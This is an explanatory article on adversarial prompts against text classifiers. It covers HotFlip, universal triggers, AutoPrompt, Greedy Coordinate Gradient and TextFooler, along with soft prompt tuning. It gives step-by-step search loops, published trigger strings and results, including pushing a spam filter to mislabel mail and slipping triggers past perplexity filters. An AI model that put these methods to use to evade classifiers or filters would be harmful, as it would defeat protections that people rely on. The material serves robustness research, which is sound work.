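# Discrete and continuous adversarial prompts against text classifiers: search cost, readability and strength

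## What are discrete and continuous adversarial prompts?

An adversarial prompt is a short addition to a text that makes a classifier give the text a wrong label. A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label film reviews as positive or negative, emails as spam or legitimate, or pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other (natural language inference). A spammer might use an adversarial prompt of three words to get an email past the filter, and a researcher might add one to film reviews to learn what a sentiment classifier responds to.

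A discrete adversarial prompt, or trigger, consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary, so anyone can type it. A continuous adversarial prompt, or soft prompt, consists of vectors (lists of real numbers) that the attacker inserts after the model has converted the input words into vectors. The inserted vectors need not match any word. Some methods search among vectors and then convert the result into tokens.

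NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classes this kind of manipulation as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input and not the trained model. NIST traces evasion of simple spam filters to work from 2004. In 2013, two groups independently began to compute the changes with gradients, which show how to alter an input to increase a model's error. This method works directly on images but is harder to apply to text because of the way a model takes in words.

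### From a review to a loss

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) includes among its positive examples a film review that begins "Visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful". A tokenizer splits the review into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. The model looks up each number in an embedding table, which has one row per token. Row $i$ is the embedding of token $i$, a vector $\mathbf{e}(i)$ of $d$ real numbers. After this lookup, the model works only with vectors.

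ModernBERT, a text encoder introduced by Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, has a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}368$ tokens. Its smaller version represents each token as a vector of $d = 768$ numbers, so its embedding table holds about 38.7 million numbers.

The network's layers combine the vectors, and the last layer, called the classification head, produces one score per class. Models built to generate text can also classify it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) replaced the layer that scores possible next tokens with a classification head, then trained the modified models on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The tasks included detecting spam and classifying IMDB film reviews.

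Suppose the classifier gives the review a score of 3 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.018. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of a chosen label's probability, so the loss for "negative" is about 4.0. If adding three words changes the scores to 0.2 for "positive" and 1.1 for "negative", the probability of "negative" rises to 0.71, the loss for that label falls to 0.34, and the classifier labels a positive review negative.

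### The attack as a minimisation

This gives the attacker something to minimise. Write $x$ for the text, $\tilde{y}$ for the wrong label the attacker wants, $f$ for the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $a$ for the added prompt. For a single input the problem is

$$\min_{a}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y},\, f(a; x)\big).$$

A universal attack looks for one prompt that works on every input, so it averages the loss over many texts:

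$$\min_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{y},\, f(a; x_i)\big).$$

Wallace and colleagues solved the averaged problem for a small sentiment classifier and got the words "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those words to the start of every positive review reduced accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Howe and colleagues worked on the single-input problem, optimising a separate ten-token addition for each text. This problem is easier for an attacker because, if the search finds the best prompt for one review, that prompt will do at least as well on that review as one that must also work on a thousand others.

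The prompt can come before the text, after it or in the middle. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, cover all these cases with a prefix, a trigger and a suffix. They also add a set of permitted triggers, which can limit the length or exclude parts of the vocabulary.

The loss can vary too. If any wrong label will do (NIST calls such an attack untargeted), the attacker can use the margin loss, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write as

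$$\max\Big(s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k + \kappa,\ 0\Big),$$

where $s_k$ is the score of class $k$, $y$ is the true label and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. This loss reaches zero as soon as some wrong class leads by $\kappa$, whereas cross-entropy keeps rewarding a more confident error. With two classes there is only one wrong label to aim for, so the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters mainly for tasks like inference, which usually has three.

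The word "prompt" also has a non-adversarial use, since developers can build classifiers from prompts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, describe classifiers that wrap each review in a template such as "It was a … movie", where the model fills the gap and its choice of word determines the label. An attacked input then contains the developer's template, the attacker's trigger and the review in one string. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, use "adversarial prompt" differently, to mean a developer's or user's instruction $P$ with typos, synonyms or other disturbances in it. In the attack defined above, $P$ stays fixed and only $a$ varies. Developers can also tune soft prompts, with the correct labels as the target (prompt tuning); the mathematics is the same except for the label in the loss.

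### Three spaces to search

The minimisation method depends on which values $a$ can take. Suppose the prompt has $L = 3$ positions and the model has $V = 50{,}000$ tokens with embeddings of $d = 768$ numbers.

If every position must hold a real token, there are $V^L = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$ candidates. A machine that tested 10,000 of them per second would need about 400 years to test them all. Howe and colleagues used ten positions, which gives about $10^{47}$ candidates.

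A probability mixture loosens the choice. Position $i$ now holds $V$ non-negative weights $\pi_{i1}, \dots, \pi_{iV}$ that add up to 1, and the network receives the weighted average of all the embeddings:

$$\mathbf{e}(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_{ij}\, \mathbf{e}(j).$$

A mixture of 60% "film" and 40% "plot" is a point on the line between those two embeddings, and there may be no word at that point. Guo and colleagues search over such mixtures. They compute the weights by applying the softmax to a matrix of $L \times V = 150{,}000$ unrestricted numbers, so the weights add up to 1 whatever those numbers are. This kind of method is called a relaxation because it replaces the choice of one token with a continuous quantity and converts back to tokens later.

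Free vectors are not constrained by the vocabulary at all. The attacker tunes $L \times d = 2{,}304$ real numbers and joins them to the embeddings of the review. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) defines soft prompts in this way, as trainable vectors $[\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m]$ placed before the embedded text, and notes that ordinary gradient descent can then optimize them.

Oddly, the space with fewer adjustable numbers is the larger one. The 150,000 weights collapse into only 2,304 coordinates once the model has averaged the embeddings, and an average can never leave the region that the real embeddings enclose. A free vector can. Every token sequence is also a mixture (with all the weight on one token per position), and every mixture yields some set of vectors, so for the same model, input and length

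$$\text{lowest loss with free vectors} \;\le\; \text{lowest loss with mixtures} \;\le\; \text{lowest loss with tokens}.$$

The inequality applies to the best points that exist, which a search may miss. It also doesn't guarantee that a continuous prompt will keep its low loss when projected back to tokens. Projection usually replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding, which can have a much higher loss.

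### Why the gradient is only a hint for tokens

A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when each input number changes slightly. With free vectors, the attacker repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same procedure works for mixtures, because shifting a little weight from "film" to "plot" changes the averaged embedding by a small amount. It doesn't work for tokens, because a token can't be changed by a small amount. Token numbers are only labels, and looking up a row in the embedding table has no derivative with respect to the row's number.

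There is a way to get some gradient information anyway, which Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain compactly. Write the token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives exactly the row that the lookup would have given, and multiplication does have a gradient. The attacker can then estimate the effect of replacing token $i$ with token $j$:

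$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \big(\mathbf{e}(j) - \mathbf{e}(i)\big)^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}(i)} \mathcal{L}.$$

This first-order estimate treats the loss as linear, which is accurate very close to the current embedding, but the other tokens may be far away. For example, suppose embeddings are one-dimensional, the loss is $(e-1)^2$, and the current token is at $e = 0$, where the slope is −2. The estimate predicts a change of −1.8 for a token at 0.9 and −6 for a token at 3, so the token at 3 looks far better. The true changes are −0.99 and +3, so switching to the token at 3 would increase the loss.

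Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts which token replacements help in a related task, the search for short texts that strongly activate internal features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked best and checked which ones raised the activation. Helpful replacements were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the top ranks held a disproportionate share of the total gain. When the researchers instead drew tokens that the language model considered likely at that position, they found many improvements that the gradient had ranked poorly. The gradient is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but the attacker still has to test the shortlisted tokens on the actual model. The gradient may be less noisy for a sentiment classifier, because many different words can change a sentiment score while some of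 these features respond to a single word, but this experiment doesn't show whether it is.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker needs access to the model to compute a gradient. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, but the weights and gradients are enough for the searches described here. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Some black-box attackers see the model's confidence scores, which they can use to estimate a gradient by testing inputs, while others see only the final label. NIST also recognises gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

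A black-box attacker can still search for triggers by trying tokens, or can optimise a trigger on their own model and hope it transfers. Soft prompts require more access, because the attacker has to insert vectors after the embedding table and an ordinary text box accepts only text. White-box results in general are best treated as worst cases, which is also why NIST studies them.

### When an attack counts as a success

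The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number right before and wrong after}}{\text{number right before}}.$$

Howe and colleagues leave out inputs that the model already gets wrong, because an error there may reflect a lack of ability and isn't evidence about robustness. Some papers report accuracy under attack instead of success rate, but a reader can roughly convert one to the other. In the film-review example, the fall in accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1% implies a success rate of at least 66% (57.1 divided by 86.2), and more if the trigger corrected some earlier mistakes.

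Success rates from different papers are often not comparable. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides successes by all altered texts, which equals the rate among correctly classified texts only if the classifier had all of them right beforehand. Xu and colleagues count a success if any trigger from a small set works, which makes success by chance more likely. In their control experiment, sets of three random five-word triggers flipped 33.0% of correctly classified items in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film-review excerpts, against 62.6% for the best optimised set. On IMDB reviews, the rates were 8.1% and 50.2%. Random words therefore reached about half of the best optimised rate on the first dataset without any search, perhaps because five added words weigh more in a short text than in a long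 one.

When a classifier changes its answer, the new answer is an error only if the original label is still correct. Adding "terrible" to a film review can make the review itself negative, so Wallace and colleagues used a list to bar sentiment words from their film-review triggers. Their inference experiments are more debatable. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03%. The resulting sentence is ungrammatical, but some readers would surely take "nobody" as a denial, so the model's new answer, "contradiction", is not plainly wrong.

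Researchers can keep an altered image looking the same to a person by requiring it to lie within a small distance of the original, for instance by capping the change in any one pixel. Text has no comparable measure. Guo and colleagues point out that inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning at an edit distance of one token. Large edits, however, can be harmless. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a line of Shakespeare that stays readable despite many misspellings, whereas changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters its meaning. Distance between embeddings is not always a reliable guide either. Two well-known attacks that swap words for synonyms rely on an embedding space specially adjusted to push antonyms apart.

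Morris and colleagues propose four separate requirements instead of a single distance measure. The altered text must keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share enough characters with the original, and not make a reader suspect tampering. Which requirements apply depends on the attacker's situation. When they tightened the constraints on one synonym attack until its output better satisfied human judges, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

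Similarly, crowd workers for *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, found the original label intact in only 61.1% to 73.9% of the cases they examined, depending on the attack. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) cites an earlier finding that as few as 65.5% of altered sentences may keep a valid label. Because attacks can change a text's meaning, *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a second, "real" success rate, estimated from human judgements of whether the meaning survived.

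Most of these figures come from attacks that rewrite the text itself, so they probably overstate the problem for added prompts, which leave every word of the review in place. A trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes" clearly preserves the review's meaning, but it is also clearly ungrammatical and suspicious. With a soft prompt, a person can check only the review, because the added vectors have no wording to judge. The claim that the true label is unchanged then depends on the convention that meaningless numbers cannot change what a review says.

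## How does a search over tokens find an adversarial prompt?

A token search usually starts with an arbitrary trigger, such as "the the the", and improves it by swapping one token at a time. With three positions and 50,000 tokens, there are about 150,000 possible single swaps, so trying them all would take about 150,000 runs of the classifier per text just to choose the first of many swaps. Practical methods try a small fraction of the swaps and differ mainly in how they choose which ones to try. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes the best-known methods, from HotFlip in 2017 to Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023, as a single line of token-flipping algorithms that use different rules of thumb to decide which tokens to flip and in what order.

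### Estimating every swap from one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effect of every possible swap from one forward pass (running the classifier on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient). The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the embedding of the current token at some position, $\mathbf{e}'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient of the loss at $\mathbf{e}$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Then

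$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}') = \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}) + (\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^{\top}\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^{\top}H(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}) + \dots$$

HotFlip uses the first-order estimate introduced earlier, which drops every term after the slope term $(\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e})^{\top}\mathbf{g}$. Since $-\mathbf{e}^{\top}\mathbf{g}$ is the same for every replacement, the ranking depends only on $\mathbf{e}'^{\top}\mathbf{g}$. Multiplying the embedding table by $\mathbf{g}$ gives this value for every token in the vocabulary at once. Wallace and colleagues note that this multiplication takes less compute than one forward pass in all the models they attacked.

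Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method to change characters inside a text, not to add a trigger. They looked for flips that raise the loss for the correct label, which is equivalent to lowering the loss for the wrong label when there are two classes. They combined flips using a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising versions of the text at each step instead of only the best. A version's score is the sum of the estimates for its flips, where each estimate uses a gradient computed after the previous flips. A search for $r$ flips needs on the order of $br$ forward and backward passes, regardless of the alphabet's size.

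The test used a classifier that sorts news items into four topics, with a beam of 10 and a limit of 10% on the share of characters changed. The search made the classifier give a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9 on more than 90% of the items. With the required confidence lowered to 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one item about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech". Character models are easy to attack this way because they build a word's vector from its letters, so a misspelling can have a vector close to those of unrelated words.

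### When the estimate picks the wrong token

The dropped curvature term can be large. Suppose a trigger has one position, embeddings have two coordinates, and the loss is

$$L(\mathbf{e}) = 2e_1 - 2e_2 + 10e_1^2 + 0.5e_2^2.$$

The current token is $a = (0,0)$, where the loss is 0 and the gradient is $(2,-2)$. The vocabulary has three other tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change | Curvature term | True loss |
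|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | (0.4, 2) | −3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| $q$ | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| $r$ | (−1, 0) | −2 | 10 | 8 |

The estimate ranks $p$ first, but switching to $p$ raises the loss from 0 to 0.4. Only $q$ is an improvement.

Repeating the step makes things worse. At $p$ the gradient is $(10, 0)$, and the estimated changes in loss are −4 for $a$, −4 for $q$ and −14 for $r$. The search moves to $r$, where the loss is 8. At $r$ the gradient is $(-18,-2)$, the estimates are −18 for $a$, −20 for $q$ and −29.2 for $p$, and the search moves back to $p$. It will alternate between $p$ and $r$ forever and never try $q$, with a large predicted improvement at every step.

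An attacker can fix this by running the classifier on the candidates before choosing one. Starting from $a$, three extra forward passes give true losses of 0.4 for $p$, −1.5 for $q$ and 8 for $r$, so the attacker chooses $q$. No other token has a lower loss, so the search can stop there. With a shortlist of only two candidates, the attacker could miss $q$, because it ties with $r$ for second place in the ranking used to pick candidates. If the shortlist held $p$ and $r$, neither would beat the current token.

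*GlitchMiner* (2024) uses a similar search to find tokens that make language models malfunction. It attributes errors in the estimate to the distance between tokens, and describes the large batches of candidates tested in later methods as a way to compensate. The curvature of the loss also matters. In the example, $q$ and $r$ are equally far from $a$ and have the same estimate, but one lowers the loss by 1.5 and the other raises it by 8, because the loss curves much more steeply along the first coordinate than along the second.

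### One trigger for many texts

Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to search for universal triggers. Their algorithm puts the current trigger in front of each text in a batch, such as positive film reviews, and computes the gradient of the loss for the wrong label. It then averages the gradients across the batch and uses the result to rank the tokens in the vocabulary. Averaging makes the search less likely to pick a token that works on only one review. For example, a swap with estimated effects of −4, +1, +1 and +1 on four reviews has an average of −0.25, so it ranks below a swap estimated to lower the loss by 1 on each.

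The algorithm then works through the trigger from left to right. At each position it takes the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, inserts each in turn, and measures the true loss on the batch. It uses a beam search, keeping the best few triggers before moving to the next position. For word triggers against sentiment classifiers, the researchers used $k = 20$ and a beam of 1, keeping only the best trigger, so one sweep over three positions tests only 60 triggers.

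Their experiments suggest that testing candidates was the important part of the search. Testing several candidates instead of using only the single best estimate greatly improved the attack on a sentiment classifier. A wider beam improved attacks on classifiers little or not at all, but it substantially improved attacks on models that answer questions about a paragraph. Starting from different words and restarting at random also made little difference to the final loss, so a sentiment classifier probably has many triggers of similar strength.

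The researchers searched for triggers on development data and measured their effect on separate test data. The sentiment classifier was a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, trained on short film-review excerpts. For negative reviews, the counterpart of "zoning tapping fiennes" was "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, with diminishing returns. In the attack on positive reviews, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 46% with one word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten.

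The same search works on characters. Wallace and colleagues optimised one invented four-character "word" against a second sentiment classifier, which derives its word vectors from spelling. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence of each pair. They averaged the gradients of two models and tested 40 candidates per step. The word "nobody" made one of the models, Decomposable Attention, label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. Triggers were much less effective against pairs that really were contradictions. The five best words lowered that model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average, and the other model's by 8. Wallace and colleagues link this difference to patterns in the training data.

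Gradients are helpful but not necessary for finding triggers this short. With one position, there are only as many candidates as words in the vocabulary, and a machine that tests 10,000 candidates per second would test 50,000 in five seconds per text. With three or more positions, it becomes hard to search without the gradient estimate, because each added position multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the vocabulary.

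The attacker may not need a set of reviews. *MINIMAL* (2021) generates a set of artificial texts for each class from the classifier itself, then runs the trigger search on those. It reports that the trigger "useless endurance useless" cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. This looks much stronger than Wallace and colleagues' result, but they had barred sentiment words such as "useless" from their triggers. A positive review with "useless" added twice at the start is arguably no longer positive. The trigger for negative reviews, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", is less open to that objection, and it cut accuracy from 80.3% to 8.1%.

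### AutoPrompt: the same search with the correct label

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a variant of this search in *AutoPrompt* to find prompts that help a model. They worked with masked language models, which predict a missing word. The input was the film review, then a few trigger tokens, then a gap for the missing word. The word predicted for the gap determined the label, as in the template classifiers that Xu and colleagues attacked.

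In each iteration, AutoPrompt uses one batch of labelled texts to compute the first-order estimate for one trigger position, and shortlists the $k$ tokens with the largest predicted gain in the probability of the correct label. It then measures the true probability with each shortlisted token in place on a separate batch and keeps the best token. This takes $k$ forward passes over the second batch, with $k$ set to 10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments. At the end of each iteration, AutoPrompt evaluates the current prompt on a third set of texts, and the search returns the best prompt from any iteration.

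The search tests candidate tokens on a fresh batch of texts because a token can look good just by suiting the texts that produced the gradient, and testing it on those same texts would hide the problem. It also keeps the best prompt from the whole run, since the last prompt may be worse than an earlier one.

The best prompt for RoBERTa, a masked language model with 355 million parameters, reached 91.4% accuracy on the film-review excerpts without any training of the model's weights. A handwritten prompt, "this movie was", reached 85.2%. The trigger in the best prompt was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which is no easier to understand than "zoning tapping fiennes". This kind of search therefore produces odd wording whether it aims for correct answers or for an attack, and nothing in either search rewards sentences that make sense.

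### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. They developed it to attack chat models, where the loss measures the probability of a chosen piece of text. Howe and colleagues adapted it to classifiers by using the cross-entropy loss for the target label instead. For one text $x$ and a wrong label $\tilde{y}$, the loop runs as follows:

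1. Add $L$ arbitrary tokens to the text as the starting trigger.
2. Run the classifier, compute $\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\tilde{y})$, and compute its gradient at each of the $L$ trigger positions.
3. At each position, rank the vocabulary by the first-order estimate and shortlist the $k$ tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
4. Create $B$ candidate triggers. For each one, copy the current trigger, pick a position at random, and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
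5. Run the classifier on the text with each candidate trigger and record the true loss.
6. Make the candidate with the lowest true loss the new trigger. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out.

For a universal trigger, steps 2 and 5 add up the gradients and losses over many texts.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt in step 4. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, even if that position already holds a good token. GCG tests replacements across all positions and makes the change that gives the lowest true loss. Zou and colleagues call this difference seemingly minor, but in their experiments on chat models it improved results considerably for the same number of tested candidates. Those experiments don't show how much it helps in attacks on a classifier where the trigger is two or three words long, since there are then few positions to choose from.

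Howe and colleagues used $L = 10$, $k = 256$ and $B = 128$. The shortlists then hold 2,560 swaps, out of roughly 500,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000, and each round tests at most 5% of the shortlisted ones. Because GCG draws candidates at random, it can miss a good swap. In the example with tokens $p$, $q$ and $r$, three independent draws from the full list would miss $q$ about 30% of the time. The published loop also adopts the best candidate without comparing it to the current trigger, so the loss can rise from one round to the next. An attacker can easily guard against this by saving the best trigger found so far.

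One of their triggers, added to an automated email about a failed download, is "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched Sitesapor before bijection pharmacological". The email's true label is "not spam", so this attack pushes the classifier towards marking a legitimate message as spam. Some of the words would be plausible in spam, but others, such as "bijection", would not.

On IMDB film reviews, Howe and colleagues ran GCG for only ten rounds, or 1,280 tested triggers, per review. The median success rate was almost 100% against the smallest classifier in the Pythia family of language models, which has 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% against the largest, which has nearly 12 billion. The trigger therefore doesn't have to be fully optimised to change a weak classifier's answer. Each round replaces one token, so if the replacements fell on random positions, three or four of the ten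 starting tokens would remain at the end.

The gradient only has to supply a reasonable shortlist of candidates, because step 5 measures the true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore predicts the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The attack can still work when the predicted gradient is somewhat wrong, because step 5 will usually rule out bad candidates.

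GCG changes one token at a time, a weakness that more accurate gradients wouldn't remove. Two new tokens might lower the loss together while either one alone raises it, so no single swap would find the improvement. How often this happens seems to depend on the target. Wallace and colleagues got similar losses from different starting points on their sentiment classifier. Cardoso and colleagues, who searched for texts that activate individual features inside a language model, found that GCG runs from different starting prompts often ended with drastically different losses, so they built several starting prompts with a beam search and improved them in parallel.

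### Searching without a gradient

If candidates are ultimately chosen by their true loss, an attacker can also search without the gradient. The crudest such method, Howe and colleagues' RandomToken attack, fills all ten positions with random tokens, checks whether the classifier has changed its answer, and if not, tries ten new tokens. It doesn't use failed guesses to improve later ones, but it needs only the final label, so it suits an attacker who can't see confidence scores. Howe and colleagues allowed it 1,280 guesses per text, which happens to match the number of triggers that ten rounds of GCG would test.

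An attacker can make better use of the same tests by replacing one random token at a time, keeping each change that lowers the loss and undoing the rest. In the worked example, this search moves to $q$ the first time it draws $q$, and rejects $p$ and $r$ however highly the gradient ranks them. The search needs confidence scores, because a label alone rarely shows whether a single swap has helped.

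How well random swaps work compared with gradient-guided ones depends on how common helpful swaps are. If one swap in 50 lowers the loss, a batch of 128 random swaps has about a 92% chance of containing at least one improvement, and the gradient adds little except a chance of finding a larger one. If only one in 1,000 helps, the chance drops to 12%, and a shortlist with a higher share of helpful swaps makes a big difference. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on chat models. A GCG variant that replaced the gradient with random numbers performed about as well as GCG itself, while HotFlip came last. This fits the idea that testing candidates matters more than using the gradient to choose them, but that may not hold for classifiers. In the character experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues found their gradient-guided search far more damaging than a greedy attack that queried the classifier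 with random character changes.

A search can also build the trigger from nothing, one token at a time. BEAST, a beam search that Howe and colleagues also adapted to classifiers, keeps seven partial triggers. At each step it extends each of them with seven possible next tokens, measures the loss for all 49 extensions, and keeps the best seven. After 25 steps and about 1,200 tests, it has a trigger of 25 tokens. BEAST takes the possible next tokens from a language model's predictions, so each one is at least somewhat plausible after the last. Classifiers don't predict next tokens, so Howe and colleagues took the suggestions from a small separate language model.

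Plausible tokens make the trigger harder to filter out. A defender can reject inputs with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and random-looking triggers tend to be rejected. On a random sample of texts, BEAST's triggers got past a perplexity filter that Howe and colleagues built. But BEAST's search is narrower, because it considers only tokens that the language model suggests and can't change an early token once later ones are in place. Howe and colleagues treat it as a weaker attack than GCG, although they ran it with smaller settings than its inventors had used.

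### Changing the text's own words

Some attacks replace words in the input rather than adding to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this with HotFlip on a sentiment classifier for film-review excerpts. Swaps chosen by gradient alone could replace "good" with "bad", which changes the correct label too, so they accepted a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings (a cosine similarity above 0.8) and were the same part of speech. They also did not replace function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 excerpts, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

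Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, had much more success with TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs the classifier's confidence scores but no gradient. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the correct label's score falls, to find which words the classifier relies on. Then, starting with the most influential word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech or that, according to a separate model, change the sentence's meaning too much. If a remaining word changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler uses it and stops, choosing the one closest in meaning if several work. Otherwise, it uses the word that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next most influential word.

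Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 texts per dataset. Against BERT, a widely used text encoder they had trained as a classifier, the attack cut accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. It took an average of 1,134 queries per review, for reviews of about 215 words. On another set of reviews, about 20 words each, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, and the attack changed 16.7% of the words, or roughly three per review. TextFooler's looser rules probably explain much of the gap between these results and HotFlip's 2%. It can change any number of words, and its similarity threshold for synonyms is 0.7, though in a different embedding space. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, it became far less successful.

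An edited review can read more naturally than one that starts with "zoning tapping fiennes", but the attacker has to repeat the search for every text because the synonyms depend on the words in it. Substitution also offers fewer options, with at most 50 possible replacements for each word and often far fewer after the checks. A trigger position can hold any token in the vocabulary because adding a trigger leaves the original review intact.

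## How is a soft prompt tuned to attack a classifier, and who could use one?

Developers tune soft prompts to make a model better at a task, and an attacker can run the same procedure with the wrong labels. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes the developer's version. The developer converts a text of $n$ tokens into a matrix $X$ with one embedding per row, places $p$ extra rows, the soft prompt $P$, in front of $X$, and runs a trained language model on the combined matrix $[P; X]$. Gradient descent then adjusts $P$ to raise the probability of the correct label, while the model's weights stay frozen.

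Tuning a soft prompt changes few numbers. For the largest model in the experiments, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers, while the model has 11 billion weights. Lester and colleagues tuned each prompt for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 texts.

They also compared starting from random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the class names. Class names worked best, although the differences disappeared in the largest model. Most models needed more than one vector, but going beyond 20 added little. An attacker also has to choose a starting point and the number of vectors, and could start from the embedding of the wrong label's name, such as "negative".

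### From a helpful prompt to an attack

*WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) adapted the helpful form of soft prompt tuning partly from an attack called adversarial reprogramming, which makes an image classifier do a different job. For example, an attacker can surround a picture of a handwritten digit with a tuned border of pixels, leaving the digit's own pixels unchanged, so that a classifier trained on photographs of objects identifies the digit. *WARP* likewise leaves the review's embeddings unchanged and tunes only the vectors inserted around them.

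WARP uses a masked language model, which computes a vector $\mathbf{h}$ for a gap in the text. Each class $c$ has a vector $\mathbf{v}_c$, and the class's score is $\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}\mathbf{h}$. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tuned the inserted vectors and the class vectors together. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, tuning only the class vectors gave an accuracy of 89.8%, and tuning one inserted vector with them gave 93.8%. Training all 355 million weights of the model gave 96.4%.

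An attacker can turn this into an attack by replacing each correct label with a wrong one. Tuning $P$ is then the same averaged minimisation as in a universal attack, but over free vectors instead of tokens. The class vectors now have to stay frozen too. Otherwise the attacker could alter the classifier itself by swapping the "positive" and "negative" vectors, which would reverse every answer without any prompt.

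### Moving the vectors

The simplest update subtracts a multiple of the gradient, where $\alpha$ is the step size:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha\,\nabla_P \mathcal{L}.$$

The gradient covers every position, so one forward and one backward pass update the whole prompt. GCG, by contrast, changes one token per round.

The example with tokens $a$, $p$, $q$ and $r$ shows what the extra freedom is worth. Its loss was

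$$L(\mathbf{e}) = 2e_1 - 2e_2 + 10e_1^2 + 0.5e_2^2,$$

and the best token was $q$, with a loss of −1.5. If the vector can go anywhere, the minimum is where both slopes are zero. Setting $2 + 20e_1 = 0$ and $-2 + e_2 = 0$ gives the point $(-0.1, 2)$, where the loss is −2.1. No token is at that point.

Gradient descent gets there easily. Starting at $a = (0,0)$ with a step size of 0.05, the first step goes to $(-0.1, 0.1)$, and after 12 steps the loss is lower than that of $q$. With a step size above 0.1, the search can fail because the loss curves so steeply along the first coordinate that each step overshoots by more than the last. The same curvature made the first-order estimate inaccurate in the token search, but here the attacker can fix the problem by taking smaller steps.

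Another common update uses only the sign of each number in the gradient:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_P \mathcal{L}).$$

Every number in the prompt then moves up or down by $\alpha$, unless its slope is zero. In the example, with signed steps of 0.1, the prompt passes $q$ after 10 steps and reaches the minimum after 20. With steps of 0.3, it never settles, because its first coordinate keeps jumping between −0.3 and 0. The attacker can shrink the steps over time or save the best vector found so far.

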